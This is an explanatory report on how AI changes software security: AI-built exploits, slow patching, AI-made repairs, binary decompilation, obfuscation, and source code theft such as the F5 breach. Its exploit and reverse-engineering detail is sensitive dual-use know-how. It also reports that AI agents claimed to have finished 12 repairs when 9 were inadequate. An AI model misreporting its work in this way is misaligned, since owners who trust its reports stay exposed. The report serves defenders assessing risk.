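Attackers also ignore most published flaws. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck counted only 1.4% as many newly exploited vulnerabilities as newly published ones. The rate was about the same for flaws found with AI, at 14 out of 1,061. The surge in flaws found with AI hadn't yet led to a matching surge in attacks, though attackers often start using a flaw months or years after publication.

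### AI that builds the exploit

Once an attacker has located the flaw by patch diffing, AI can help turn it into a working attack. Anthropic says engineers there with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning.

OpenAI measures this skill with ExploitGym, a set of tests in which an AI agent has to turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit. VPN Central's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5-Cyber to Help Defenders Find and Patch Vulnerabilities Faster* gives scores of 25.95% for GPT-5.5 and 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber. By November 2026 GPT-6 Cyber had reached 48.5%, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026). OpenAI initially limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved partners, so its score is a better guide to what attackers may have soon than to what they have now.

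The same model did better on Linux. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that it reproduced 1,724 kernel vulnerabilities and built 948 working exploits. If all the exploits came from those vulnerabilities, the model exploited 55% of them. Each exploit lets someone with limited access to a computer take full control of it. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts the cost at about $1,280 per vulnerability.

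OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that its agents searched the kernel for flaws rather than starting from published fixes, then confirmed the flaws, tested whether they were exploitable and wrote patches, in one automated run that cost $1.2 million. An attacker who starts from a fix can skip most of the search, so each exploit might cost less. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) points out that most research on turning patches into attacks has dealt with ordinary programs rather than kernels, so there is less evidence about building kernel exploits from fixes.

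### How slowly people install fixes

Organisations install fixes much more slowly than self-updating browsers do, even for flaws that attackers are known to use. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of such flaws, and the security company Qualys analysed more than a billion records of how organisations dealt with them. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports that 35% of cases (each case is one flaw on one system) were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw in 2025, up from 27% the year before. About 9% had no prospect of a fix any time soon.

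Organisations closed more cases than ever, but the total number of cases had grown from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. A flaw that the owner removes before release never adds to this workload, so administrators have more time for the rest.

Verizon's annual report on data breaches uses a stricter measure. According to a passage quoted by Eclypsium, which sells hardware and firmware security, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list in 2025, down from 38%. The median time for a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. An organisation that updates 990 of its 1,000 machines would do well on Qualys's measure but might not count as fully fixed on Verizon's. Verizon's data end in October 2025 (CPO Magazine, 2026), before the surge in AI-found flaws.

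Devices at the edge of a network, such as the VPN appliances that let staff connect from home, are exposed to the internet but often go unpatched. Organisations fully fixed only about 54% of the edge-device flaws examined in the previous edition of Verizon's report, and took a median of 32 days to do so, according to SecurityWeek.

### Two days against eighteen

Suppose 100 organisations each run one copy of the photo viewer and install its fix at the speed Qualys measured, so that 35 copies are still vulnerable after 28 days and 9 never get the fix. If the others install it at a steady rate, the percentage still vulnerable after t days is about

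9 + 91 × e^(−t/22.4)

Half the copies are safe after about 18 days. How many are vulnerable when the attack begins depends on how quickly the attacker works:

| When the attack is ready | Copies still vulnerable |
|---|---|
| Before the fix exists | 100 |
| 12 hours after the fix (Epoch AI's fastest Firefox attack) | 98 |
| 2 days after (Epoch AI's time limit) | 92 |
| 18 days after | 50 |
| 80 days after (VulnCheck's median) | 12 |
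| The owner removed the flaw before release | 0 |

An attacker who needs two days is ready 16 days before half the users are safe. If everyone who patches did so twice as fast, 85 copies would still be vulnerable on day two instead of 92. Faster patching would shorten the attack that follows but do little to prevent it. CISA now advises organisations to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days. In this example, 89 copies would still be vulnerable at that point.

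The table combines figures from different kinds of software, so it gives only a rough idea. Qualys also started counting when CISA listed a flaw, after attackers had begun using it. Some organisations had patched before then, and others may have hurried because of the listing. For a browser that updates itself, the numbers would fall much faster.

### Devices that never update

Some products never get a fix, because the manufacturer has stopped making updates or the owner doesn't install them, so attackers can keep using old flaws in them for years. Cisco's research group, Talos, found that the most frequently attacked flaws of 2025 included one from 2017 in PHPUnit and one from 2021 in Log4j. Both are components that developers build into other software, so the people running that software may not know they have them. In VulnCheck's data for the first half of 2026, 55 flaws were more than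 four years old when someone first reported an attack on them.

Suppose a company builds the viewer's code into a digital photo frame that can't be updated, and people use the frame for eight years. The length check protects frame owners only if the developer adds it before the frame ships. A fix to the desktop viewer two years later could make the frames less safe, because it would reveal a flaw that the frames will have for another six years. Schneier was least confident about products like these, but scanning before release could help them most.

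An update also doesn't remove an attacker who has already broken in. Kutscher describes BRICKSTORM, malware that attackers install on network devices. It often survives reboots and standard clean-up, and has sometimes stayed in place for nearly 400 days.

### When the fix is wrong

The discussion so far has assumed that the fix works. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested how often AI repairs do. They gave three AI systems 209 publicly known vulnerabilities, mostly memory errors, and asked each system both to attack and to repair them. An attack counted as a success if it reproduced the original failure. A repair counted as a success if the program compiled and that failure no longer occurred.

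| Model and agent scaffold | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in OpenCode | 201 (96%) | 178 (85%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 167 (80%) | 120 (57%) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenCode | 161 (77%) | 175 (84%) |

GPT-5.3-Codex made slightly more successful repairs than successful attacks, but the difference could be due to chance. It looks like the best model for defenders only because it was worse at attacking, and it made three fewer successful repairs than GPT-5.5. Thirty of the flaws were out-of-bounds writes, the same type as the missing length check, and the three systems repaired 26, 18 and 29 of them.

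These flaws were public, so the answers might have been in the models' training data. Heldt and colleagues therefore also tested seven systems in five environments with no public solution. Four contained flaws the researchers had investigated, and they built the fifth. In these environments, the systems could earn partial credit, and a repair had to keep the program working. Repairs scored higher than attacks in two environments and lower in three. In two of those three, no system earned any credit for a repair.

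The open-weight GLM-5.3 had the highest average repair score of the seven, at 0.32 out of 1, but it scored 0.59 for attacks. These results don't establish that AI is generally better at attack, because attack and repair scores measure different things and the researchers used only a few environments, chosen from areas they knew well. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that an owner can simply hand the repairs to an AI agent. Agents claimed to have finished a repair in 12 of the nonpublic cases, but 9 of those repairs were inadequate.

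A repair can also stop one attack but leave the software open to others. After the original exploit stopped working, Heldt and colleagues tried others, and at least one succeeded in 92 of 524 test intervals (18%). Some of these intervals captured unfinished work, and many came from the same sessions, so the share of finished repairs that would fail could be higher or lower than 18%.

The researchers also let an attacker read each repair and respond to it. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code, but a round also counted as an attacker's win if the repair broke the program. In one round that the researchers examined closely, the repair stopped the original exploit, but the attacker read the code and found a way around it.

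An owner who makes such a mistake before release has time to correct it. Suppose the viewer accepts captions in two file formats, and the developer adds the length check for only one. If the viewer hasn't shipped, the owner can scan the code again, find the second gap and close it before any user is at risk. If the viewer is already in use, the incomplete fix draws attackers to the caption code, while people who installed the update believe they are safe. The owner then has to release a second update, which users also have to install.

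In the release with 100 flaws, the owner made 80 fixes. If 18% of them left another way in, about 14 would need more work. That would add some days of testing before release, but after release attackers could know where to look for those 14 flaws.

In 2025, Microsoft's first patch for a SharePoint flaw left a similar flaw open. Help Net Security reports that at least two groups exploited the second flaw before Microsoft fixed it, and three more later used it against organisations that hadn't yet installed the second patch.

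### Whether late fixes cost 100 times more

Laurent Bossavit could find no study behind the claim, often used to argue for early testing, that a bug costs up to 100 times as much to fix after release as during design. A widely copied chart, attributed to the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute", puts the relative cost at 1 during design, 6.5 during programming, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. In *The Leprechauns of Software Engineering*, Bossavit traced these figures to a 1987 textbook by Roger Pressman, which cites notes from a 1981 IBM training course.

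Barry Boehm published better-documented figures in 1981, but they came largely from big projects of the 1970s, when changing a finished program was much harder. In 2001, Boehm and Victor Basili wrote that the ratio was closer to 5 for small, non-critical systems. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), Tim Menzies and colleagues examined 171 projects from 2006 to 2014 and found no consistent sign that problems took longer to fix when developers dealt with them later.

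The argument for fixing security flaws before release doesn't depend on the multiplier, which is about developers' work on bugs in general. Writing the missing length check takes a few minutes whether or not the viewer has shipped. Most of the extra burden after release comes from everything besides writing the fix, and much of it falls on people other than the developers.

Suppose the check takes an hour, including review, if the developer catches the mistake before release. After release, the owner's staff might spend 40 hours confirming the report, repairing every supported version and publishing the update. If 10,000 customers then spend 15 minutes each installing it, that adds 2,500 hours, even if nobody attacks them. The late fix takes 40 times as much work if the owner counts only its own staff's time, and about 2,500 times as much if it also counts its customers' time. The second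 figure would be higher with more customers, so no single multiplier fits all software. An owner that counts only its own staff's time will also tend to scan too little, because its customers bear most of the burden of the mistakes it misses.

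## Finding bugs in binaries with decompilers and language models

Attackers can compare two versions of a program to find flaws that the owner has already fixed. To find an unfixed flaw in a closed-source product, they have to search the whole binary. They have long found such flaws. Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) report in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* that 46.5% of the vulnerabilities on CISA's list of exploited flaws come from vendors that don't release their source code.

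The owner's benefit from keeping source code private depends on Anderson's λ, which is how many times longer it takes to find a flaw without the source. Anderson cited an estimate of 3 to 5 in 2005, but that was for human testers. For AI, λ could be lower or higher, depending on how much models rely on the names and comments found only in source code.

### What the compiler throws away

The photo viewer's flawed function might look like this in the source code:

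```c
void copy_caption(Photo *photo, Caption *caption) {
    /* photo->text has room for 256 characters */
    for (int i = 0; i < caption->length; i++)
        photo->text[i] = caption->text[i];
}
```

A decompiler, a tool that reconstructs readable code from a binary, would recover something like this:

```c
void FUN_00401a30(long param_1, long param_2) {
  int iVar1;
  for (iVar1 = 0; iVar1 < *(int *)(param_2 + 8); iVar1 = iVar1 + 1) {
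    *(char *)(param_1 + 0x40 + iVar1) =
        *(char *)(*(long *)(param_2 + 0x10) + iVar1);
  }
}
```

The loop has survived, but the function's name is now its address, and the caption's length is "the number stored 8 bytes into the second thing". The comment is gone for good. So is the number 256, which matters more because nothing in the recovered function shows how much room there is for the caption. The attacker has to work that out from other parts of the program, while in the source code the definition of a photo would give the size.

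This example is also easier than most because the recovered loop has the same shape as the original. Compilers usually optimise code for release, which can rearrange the steps or replace a familiar operation with an unfamiliar one. *Enhancing Reverse Engineering* (2024) attributes language models' poor results on decompiled code at the time to such changes and to the missing names and comments.

Some vendors publish part of this information. Microsoft's symbol files for Windows, for example, list the names of functions and of some of the data they use. But even with these files, a lot is missing. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, measured how often decompilers could name the piece of data an instruction used, rather than just give its position in memory. Ghidra, a free decompiler, did so 2% of the time, and the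 commercial tools Binary Ninja and IDA Pro 9% and 14%.

A flaw in Windows' printing service shows why this makes the search harder. One function frees an old block of memory, reserves a new one and copies data into it. If two requests arrive together, one can free the block that the other is about to fill. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (Lee, Kim and Zhang, 2026) prints the decompiled function, in which the shared block appears only as position 10 in an unnamed object. To recognise the flaw, a reader has to know that the service handles several requests at once and that no other code makes them run one at a time, neither of which is visible in the function.

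### Turning machine code back into source

Language models can help by tidying up decompiler output. DeGPT renames variables, simplifies the code and adds comments. Other systems, such as ReSym and GenNm, concentrate on predicting the lost names or types. In the viewer, if another function prints the error message "caption missing" when `param_2` is empty, a model might rename `param_2` to `caption`. Messages like this survive compilation because the program has to print them.

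A model can also skip the decompiler and translate machine code into C itself. SLaDe, an early system that did this, recovered working programs more often than Ghidra, according to *Statistical Analysis of Executability and Program Equivalence in Decompilation* (2026). But it handled one function at a time and needed a separate model for each type of processor. LLM4Decompile, released in 2024, became the standard point of comparison for later systems.

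Researchers judge the recovered code in several ways. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (2026) defines recompilability as whether a standard compiler accepts the code without manual repair. *CoDe-R* (2026) uses a stricter measure, re-executability, which it defines as the percentage of recovered programs that compile and also pass a set of tests. *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (2026) scores readability separately, since code can work and still be hard to follow.

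*SK2Decompile* (2025) gives re-executability scores for four systems on short programming exercises:

| System | Compiled without optimisation | Compiled with heavy optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| LLM4Decompile | 67% | 28% |
| Idioms | 71% | 11% |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 50% |
| SK2Decompile | 87% | 58% |

The last column is closer to what attackers face because owners normally optimise the version they ship. GPT-5-mini, a small general-purpose model, did much better on optimised code than two systems built for decompilation.

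These scores are weak evidence of how well a system helps find flaws. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026) points out that researchers mostly test such systems on highly constrained benchmarks, and passing the tests doesn't guarantee that the recovered code still contains a flaw from the original. A model that has seen thousands of copying loops that check the length first might add such a check to the viewer's recovered code, even if the original program lacks one. The recovered code would still pass every test with an ordinary caption, but anyone searching it for flaws would wrongly conclude that the viewer was safe. A model could also introduce a flaw that the real program doesn't have.

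Checking findings against the original binary is a simple precaution against both mistakes. When Carlini and colleagues used Mythos Preview on closed-source software, the model first reconstructed plausible source code. They then gave it both that code and the binary, and told it to check its findings against the binary. Older tools adapt less easily to decompiled code, and *VulDec* (2026) notes that static analysis tools made for source code tend to perform worse on it or fail.

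### The same hunt with and without source

*MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how much source code helps an attacker. Five AI agents attacked 13 Android apps, either with only the package that users install or with the source code as well. The researchers had obfuscated the packages to make them hard to read. In some tests, the agent had to write a malicious app that attacked the target app on the same phone. In others, it attacked the target app's server from an ordinary user's account. An attack succeeded if it broke one of the security rules the researchers had written for that app, such as who may read a file.

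Each agent had two tries at each task. Counting a task as a success if either try worked, the results were:

| | Package only | Package and source |
|---|---|---|
| Successful tasks, out of 125 | 36 (29%) | 41 (33%) |
| Different vulnerabilities found | 12 | 17 |

The agents found seven vulnerabilities only when they had the source code and two only when they didn't. The source was therefore useful to an owner, who wants to find every flaw. An attacker who needed only one way in would have gained little from it.

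The experiment may understate the value of source code. Each try lasted at most two hours and ended with a single attack, so an agent could stop at the easiest flaw. Three vulnerabilities accounted for nearly half of all successful tries. The apps were open source, so the models may have seen the code in training. Android packages also usually keep more of a program's structure than machine code compiled from C++. The two Claude agents succeeded equally often with and without the source, but they refused to continue in 25% and 42% of their tries, which could have hidden a difference.

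Every successful attack broke a rule specific to one app, rather than crashing the app or leaking a planted secret. For example, the home-automation app Home Assistant accepted location reports from any other app on the phone. Since Home Assistant can unlock the front door when the phone arrives home, a malicious app could unlock it by faking the phone's location. Such flaws resemble the exposed private album, and the agents found many of them without source code or design documents.

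In *ASSEMBLAGE-DEEPHISTORY*, Liu, Fleischmann and colleagues (2026) ran a narrower test with machine code compiled from C and C++. They asked five models which of five functions from the same program contained a known vulnerability, so a random guess would be right 20% of the time. When the models also had a description of the flaw and its fix, they chose correctly 79% to 88% of the time from the source code and 52% to 82% from Ghidra's output. Accuracy was six percentage points lower with Ghidra's output than with source code for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model on binaries, and 27 points lower for Gemma 4, a small open-weight model.

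On average, the description raised the models' accuracy by 46 to 60 points, and the source code raised it by 5 to 20. Without the description, every model did about as well as random guessing, even with the source. The test therefore can't show how much source code helps in a search for unknown flaws. The models also couldn't run the program to check their answers. But the results suggest that a published fix can reveal more about a flaw than the source code would.

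### An estimate of λ for names alone

Kim and colleagues' Windows experiment allows a rough estimate of part of λ, because they tracked how many flaws a model found as its search went on. They gave GPT-6 Sol the binaries of 12 parts of the Windows kernel, with and without Microsoft's symbols, and measured each search in tokens, the word fragments that a model produces. With symbols and Ghidra, the model found an average of 46 flaws in total after a million tokens per target, and 70 after two million. Without symbols, it needed two million to find 44.

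Removing the names therefore slowed the search by slightly more than a factor of two. This figure is rough because the researchers ran the search without symbols only once, and the loss occurred entirely in the code that handles disks and files. Full source code also contains comments, types and structure that symbols don't, so the full λ for this model and this software is probably higher, and could still be as high as the estimate Anderson cited. But a λ of that size matters less than it used to, because an owner can get the same benefit by paying for more computing to run a longer scan.

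The strongest models seem to understand binaries almost as well without names. Spence and colleagues wrote 19 private programs, averaging about 17,000 lines each, so that no model could recognise them from its training. They asked 11 models to work out what the binaries did, for example by reconstructing a secret file format. In the main comparison of eight models, removing the symbols lowered the scores of the four weakest by 50% to 71% and of three stronger ones by 10% to 15%. GPT-6 Astra's score didn't fall. These tasks involved understanding programs rather than finding flaws in them, and Windows is far larger, so this doesn't contradict the result for GPT-6 Sol. But it suggests that the part of λ that comes from names will shrink as models improve.

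The security company Aikido reports a much bigger advantage for source code in AI penetration tests. In its analysis of 1,000 tests, those with full source access found seven times as many critical issues as those with partial knowledge of the target. This figure comes from a single vendor that sells security testing, and customers who hand over their source may differ from those who don't. Zhang and colleagues' results don't support a gap that large, but their experiment allowed only one attack per try, so it was poorly suited to detecting one.

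### What AI has found in closed-source products

AI can find new flaws in important software without its source code. Carlini and colleagues say Mythos Preview found some in closed-source browsers and operating systems, including firmware flaws that let the researchers take full control of smartphones. They gave no total because the owners hadn't yet fixed the flaws. Lee and colleagues found 39 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Windows binaries and received $203,000 in rewards for them.

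The best figures on cost come from Kim and colleagues, who ran seven models on the same 12 parts of Windows, with symbols:

| Model | Flaws found | Computing cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 116 | $37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56 | $175 |
| Grok 4.7 | 25 | $165 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | 19 | $11 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 15 | $165 |
| GLM 5.3 (open-weight) | 13 | $386 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | $23 |

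For comparison, Carlini and colleagues spent just under $20,000 searching OpenBSD's source code, which produced several dozen findings at perhaps a few hundred dollars each. This shows that a search is now affordable even without source code, but the programs and models were different, so binaries may not be cheaper to search.

The models searched a December 2025 version of Windows. Across all the experiments, they found 146 different flaws that could still crash the September 2026 version. Most could only crash the computer or reveal information. In the comparison of the seven models, 64 findings were of the more serious kinds that could let an attacker run code or gain extra privileges. Only ten of those still worked in September, and Microsoft's updates had repaired nearly all the others. That is encouraging for defenders, but the repairs came after release, when users had already been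 running the flawed code.

The searches also missed many vulnerabilities. By comparing Windows updates, the researchers identified 228 that Microsoft fixed in these programs between January and September. The seven models together found only 58 of them. Outsiders may have reported many of the other 170, so the gap doesn't measure what Microsoft gained from having the source. But a software owner that knew of 170 flaws attackers' tools were likely to miss would clearly be ahead if it fixed them before those tools improved.

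Different models also found different flaws. The seven models found 70 flaws that still worked in September, but only 16 of these were found by more than one model. Further searches with GPT-6 Sol alone, using various decompilers, added 76 more. The "same tool, same flaws" row in the example of a release with 100 flaws therefore looks optimistic for software as large as Windows.

Attackers who run models on their own computers were at a clear disadvantage here, since the best open-weight model found 19 flaws and GPT-6 Sol found 116. They may soon catch up. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models of four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, that gap was six to ten months.

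### What the owner can still do better

An owner can build a version of the program for finding flaws. A build with AddressSanitizer, for example, would catch a caption that is too long for its space but too short to crash the ordinary viewer. The owner can also switch off optimisation, add checks, or compile the caption code on its own to test it without starting the whole viewer.

Attackers have substitutes for some of these aids. Windows includes Driver Verifier, which can stop a kernel program that misuses memory, and Kim and colleagues used it when checking the models' reports. But an attacker without good tools wastes more effort. Without symbols, GPT-6 Sol ran more experiments per target than it did with them (936 against 774), but only 1.4% crashed Windows, compared with 2.7%. When it had symbols but no decompiler or other tools for reading the code, it found 67% fewer flaws than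 with Ghidra.

Proving that a flaw is real can be harder than spotting it. Lee and colleagues gave coding agents 20 Windows components with 64 functions known to be vulnerable. OpenAI's Codex identified 61 of the functions and Anthropic's Claude Code 49, but with their default tools neither could produce a crash to prove a flaw was real. Lee and colleagues' own agent, which had a debugger and other tools suited to Windows, confirmed 67.5% of its cases. The same tools also made the other two agents competitive, so this obstacle lasts only until someone builds and shares such tools.

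The owner's documents may stay useful for longer. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview can reliably distinguish what code is supposed to do from what it actually does, recognising, for example, that a login function should admit only authorised users. Names and comments in the source often state the code's purpose, but a model working from a binary has to infer it. If the rule that grandparents may see a private album but not share it appears only in the design documents, a model cannot recover it from the binary, however well it reads machine code.

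### Scrambling the binary

Owners can obfuscate a binary, which makes its code harder to read without changing what it does. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) gives the example of a function that sorts numbers with two short loops. After obfuscation, the loops become a long list of numbered fragments, and the program jumps between them in an order that the reader has to reconstruct. Some branches are fake and never run.

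Obfuscation used to work well against AI. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026) cites research in which two common techniques, scrambling the order of the code and adding fake branches, each cut the success rate of decompilation by more than 70%.

Spence and colleagues tested much stronger protection, including encrypted code and traps for debuggers, and the result depended almost entirely on the model:

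| Model | Score without protection (out of 6) | Score with protection | Increase in cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33 | 0.32 | At least 9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.69 | 2.50 | 3.4 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | Near the maximum | 0.10 lower | 1.5 times |

Obfuscation nearly stopped one leading model, but made the newest one only about 50% more expensive to use. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refused many of the tasks on safety grounds, and an attacker would meet the same refusals. These refusals won't protect a software owner once an open-weight model of similar ability exists.

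Obfuscation also hinders outsiders who want to help. A researcher who would have reported the missing length check may give up on a scrambled viewer, while a well-funded attacker pays for the extra work and continues. Because obfuscation leaves the flaw in place, an owner with a fixed budget would usually do better to spend it on a second scan of the source, which could find the flaw and let the owner fix it.

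An owner also cannot hide code that is already public. Spence and colleagues took an open-source compression program, changed about 200 lines and compiled it. GPT-5.6 Sol solved every version for about $2 each. For a compression program written from scratch, the cost was about $31 per version, and the model fully solved seven of the eight. Closed-source products often contain open-source libraries, so an attacker may recognise large parts of the binary and can search the public source of those parts for bugs instead.

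### Code that never leaves the server

Outsiders have the least to analyze when software runs as a hosted service, because they have no server code to decompile. They can read the scripts the site sends to browsers or decompile its phone app, but these mainly show how to send requests to the server, not what the server does with them.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests without source code, the agents that attacked servers all broke into the same 2 of 12. When they attacked apps on the phone, they succeeded against 2 to 7 of 13. The type of attack probably explains part of the difference, since an app on the phone has more ways to interfere with other apps.

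The attacker also can no longer experiment in private. GPT-6 Sol ran more than 13,000 experiments to find its 116 Windows flaws, and crashed its test machines 431 times. It could do so unnoticed because the researchers had their own copies of Windows. An attacker testing the photo website would have to send every malformed photo to the owner's server. The owner could notice the crashes, block the account and use the attacker's photos to find the flaw, then repair it for every customer at once.

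This protects a service much better against some flaws than others. Finding the missing length check might take thousands of strange uploads, but an attacker could find the exposed private album with one ordinary-looking request. If the server reads photos with an open-source library, the attacker can also search that library for flaws on their own computer and send the website only the one photo that exploits a flaw.

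However, λ could be very large for code that its owner both wrote and runs. An AI scan before launch can read every line, while an attacker has to infer how the program works from its outputs, unless someone steals the source code.

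## Stolen and leaked source code

A thief who copies a closed product's source code can search it for vulnerabilities almost as easily as its owner can. Theft makes the most difference for hosted services, whose code outsiders normally never see. If the thief also takes unreleased code or private bug reports, the owner can also lose the extra time it had to fix vulnerabilities before attackers could find them.

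### The F5 breach

F5, a Seattle technology company, makes BIG-IP, a group of products that direct network traffic to servers and help protect them. Its customers include government agencies and 85% of the Fortune 500, according to a Bloomberg story in Insurance Journal (2025). People briefed by F5 told Bloomberg that state-backed hackers got in in late 2023 through F5's own software, which staff had left exposed to the internet against the advice F5 gives its customers. The hackers then did almost nothing for more than a year. F5 discovered them on August 9, 2025, about 20 months after the break-in. Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026) puts their stay at 12 months or more.

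The hackers reached the system where F5 develops BIG-IP and another where its engineers share knowledge. F5's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors, says the hackers copied parts of the BIG-IP source code and information about undisclosed vulnerabilities that F5 was working on. Some files described how a small percentage of customers had set up their systems. F5 found no sign that the hackers had altered its code or its release process, and outside security firms that reviewed the evidence agreed.

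F5 announced the breach on October 15, more than two months after discovering it. The US Justice Department had decided in September that a delay was warranted. F5 released fixes on the day of the announcement, and CISA ordered federal agencies to find and update their F5 products by October 22. CISA warned in the order that the source code could give the hackers a technical advantage (quoted in FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01*, 2025).

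The bug reports were probably the more urgent problem. *Threat Brief*, from Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that thieves normally need time to find flaws in stolen source code, but reports of unfixed flaws let them skip much of that work. F5 disclosed 45 flaws that quarter, up from six the quarter before, which suggests it was hurrying to fix what the hackers had read about. During the 67 days between the discovery and the announcement, the hackers could have known about flaws that F5's customers had no fix for. They may have had the files much longer, since F5 hasn't said when they copied them.

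A week after the announcement, F5's *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025) said the October updates fixed the high-severity flaws in the stolen files. Customers had downloaded the new versions 24,000 times. F5 also planned to pay outsiders for reports of further flaws.

### Whether the hackers used what they took

In October 2025, F5 knew of no attacks that used the flaws in the stolen files. In March 2026, it learned that attackers were exploiting CVE-2025-53521, one of the flaws it had fixed on the day of the announcement. F5 had thought this flaw could only knock a BIG-IP system offline, but attackers were using it to run their own code. F5 raised the flaw's severity score from 7.5, as recorded in NCSC New Zealand's *CVE-2025-53521 affecting F5 Big-IP Access Policy Manager* (2026), to 9.8 out of 10. Some administrators may have put off the update because of the lower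 score.

Beazley Security's *Critical Vulnerability Under Active Exploitation in F5 BIG-IP APM (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026) concludes that attackers "appear to have used the stolen data", but gives no evidence. The attackers could have learned about the flaw from the stolen files, compared BIG-IP before and after the October fix, or found it independently. An attack before October 15 would rule out the comparison, but F5's advisory doesn't give the date the attacks began. It is also unclear whether the stolen files covered this flaw.

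Patch diffing can't explain a second case, because attackers were exploiting the flaw before F5 fixed it. *F5 fixes actively exploited zero-day flaw in BIG-IP APM* (Constantin, 2026) reports that F5 fixed this flaw, another critical one in the same product, in September 2026. It has no known link to the theft. It may have been in the stolen code, since it affected two product lines that F5 already sold in 2025, but a later update could have introduced it. If it was in the stolen code, F5 and its outside reviewers had missed it for nearly a year after the announcement.

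Tracing an attack to stolen code is hard because it is rarely clear from an exploit how its maker found the flaw. F5 may also be unable to establish exactly what the hackers read and when. Many companies delete their logs after about a year to save money, and hackers often stay quiet for that long so that the evidence of their arrival disappears. Some attacks also go unnoticed. A copy of F5's bug reports on an attacker's server would be much stronger evidence, as would attacks on several flaws from the stolen list before F5 had fixed them.

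No public evidence of that kind exists for F5, but there are good reasons for suspicion. The hackers used Brickstorm, malware that can survive standard clean-up. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that, according to Mandiant, the group behind Brickstorm steals source code from technology providers, searches it for bugs and uses those bugs to break into the providers' customers. People familiar with the breach blamed Chinese state-backed hackers, but a Chinese official called the accusation groundless.

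### Other thefts and leaks

Outsiders have seen Microsoft's private source code several times. In September 2020, somebody posted source code for Windows XP online. Microsoft had stopped supporting XP years earlier, so any flaw found in the code would probably stay unfixed on computers that still ran it. That December, Microsoft (2020) disclosed that intruders had viewed its source code through an internal account that didn't have permission to change anything. They were the intruders behind the SolarWinds attack, which reached many organisations through a network management program.

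Midnight Blizzard used information from stolen company emails to get into some of Microsoft's code repositories in 2024. The immediate danger this time came from secrets such as passwords and keys, which can unlock other systems immediately, without any search for flaws. Microsoft said the group was trying to use secrets it had found, in a statement quoted by Dissent (2024) in *Update on Microsoft Actions Following Attack by Nation State Actor Midnight Blizzard*. No attack has been publicly traced to a flaw that someone found in the code from any of these three incidents.

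In 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent. Users already had the program on their own computers, so the leak mainly made its code easier to read. No one has clearly traced an attack to a flaw found in the leaked code.

Several other companies had source code stolen that year. *Meta Says Hackers Took Code, Personal Data of 1,500 in GitHub Breach* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that hackers used stolen credentials to take source code from Meta. In November, a hacker used an employee's GitHub account to steal internal source code and customer records, but not customers' password vaults, from the password manager company 1Password, according to *1Password Breach Exposes Customer Data, Internal Source Code* (Kovacs, 2026). The business software company SAP began investigating a similar theft the same month. The attackers reportedly used employees' access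 tokens to copy and change its source code, according to *SAP investigates suspected attack impacting source code* (Jones, 2026). None of these thefts has been publicly linked to later attacks on flaws in the stolen code, but little time has passed.

The hacker at 1Password also submitted malicious code. Someone who can change a program can add a flaw instead of having to find one. Scanning each change before release might catch the added flaw, but only if the hacker can't use the stolen account to skip or disable the scan.

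Thieves can also sell or share stolen code, which makes later attacks even harder to trace. In September, someone offered code from the AI company Mistral for sale. *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) reports that the company denied a new breach and that the code looked much like material leaked in May. A buyer who later exploited a flaw in that code might have no connection to the thief.

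### What AI changes for a thief

Before AI, an expert team could spend months searching a large stolen program for flaws. AI should make this much faster. That expectation is based on searches of code that researchers were free to read, such as Anthropic's two-week scan of Firefox, and there is no well-documented case of thieves using AI to find flaws in stolen code. A thief could run an open-weight model on their own computers, so no AI company would see the stolen code.

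Speed may have mattered little at F5, where the hackers had about 20 months and probably had experts. It matters more if the owner discovers a theft within days and starts its own search, because a thief using AI may now finish first. AI also helps criminals who could never have assembled an expert team. Someone who buys a company's source code might now be able to find flaws in it by paying only for computing.

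Private bug reports may become even more valuable than the code. In Liu and colleagues' test, a description of the flaw helped the models far more than the source code did. Even reports of flaws the owner has already fixed could give a thief thousands of starting points for variant analysis, the kind of search Big Sleep ran on SQLite.

### How much a scan reduces the damage

An owner who has already scanned the code and fixed the flaws should lose less when somebody steals it. After learning in September 2026 that private code had leaked in May, the security company CrowdSec (2026) said the leak shouldn't pose an immediate threat because the company had regularly audited the code for its hosted service. It added that most of the leaked code had changed significantly in the four months since the leak.

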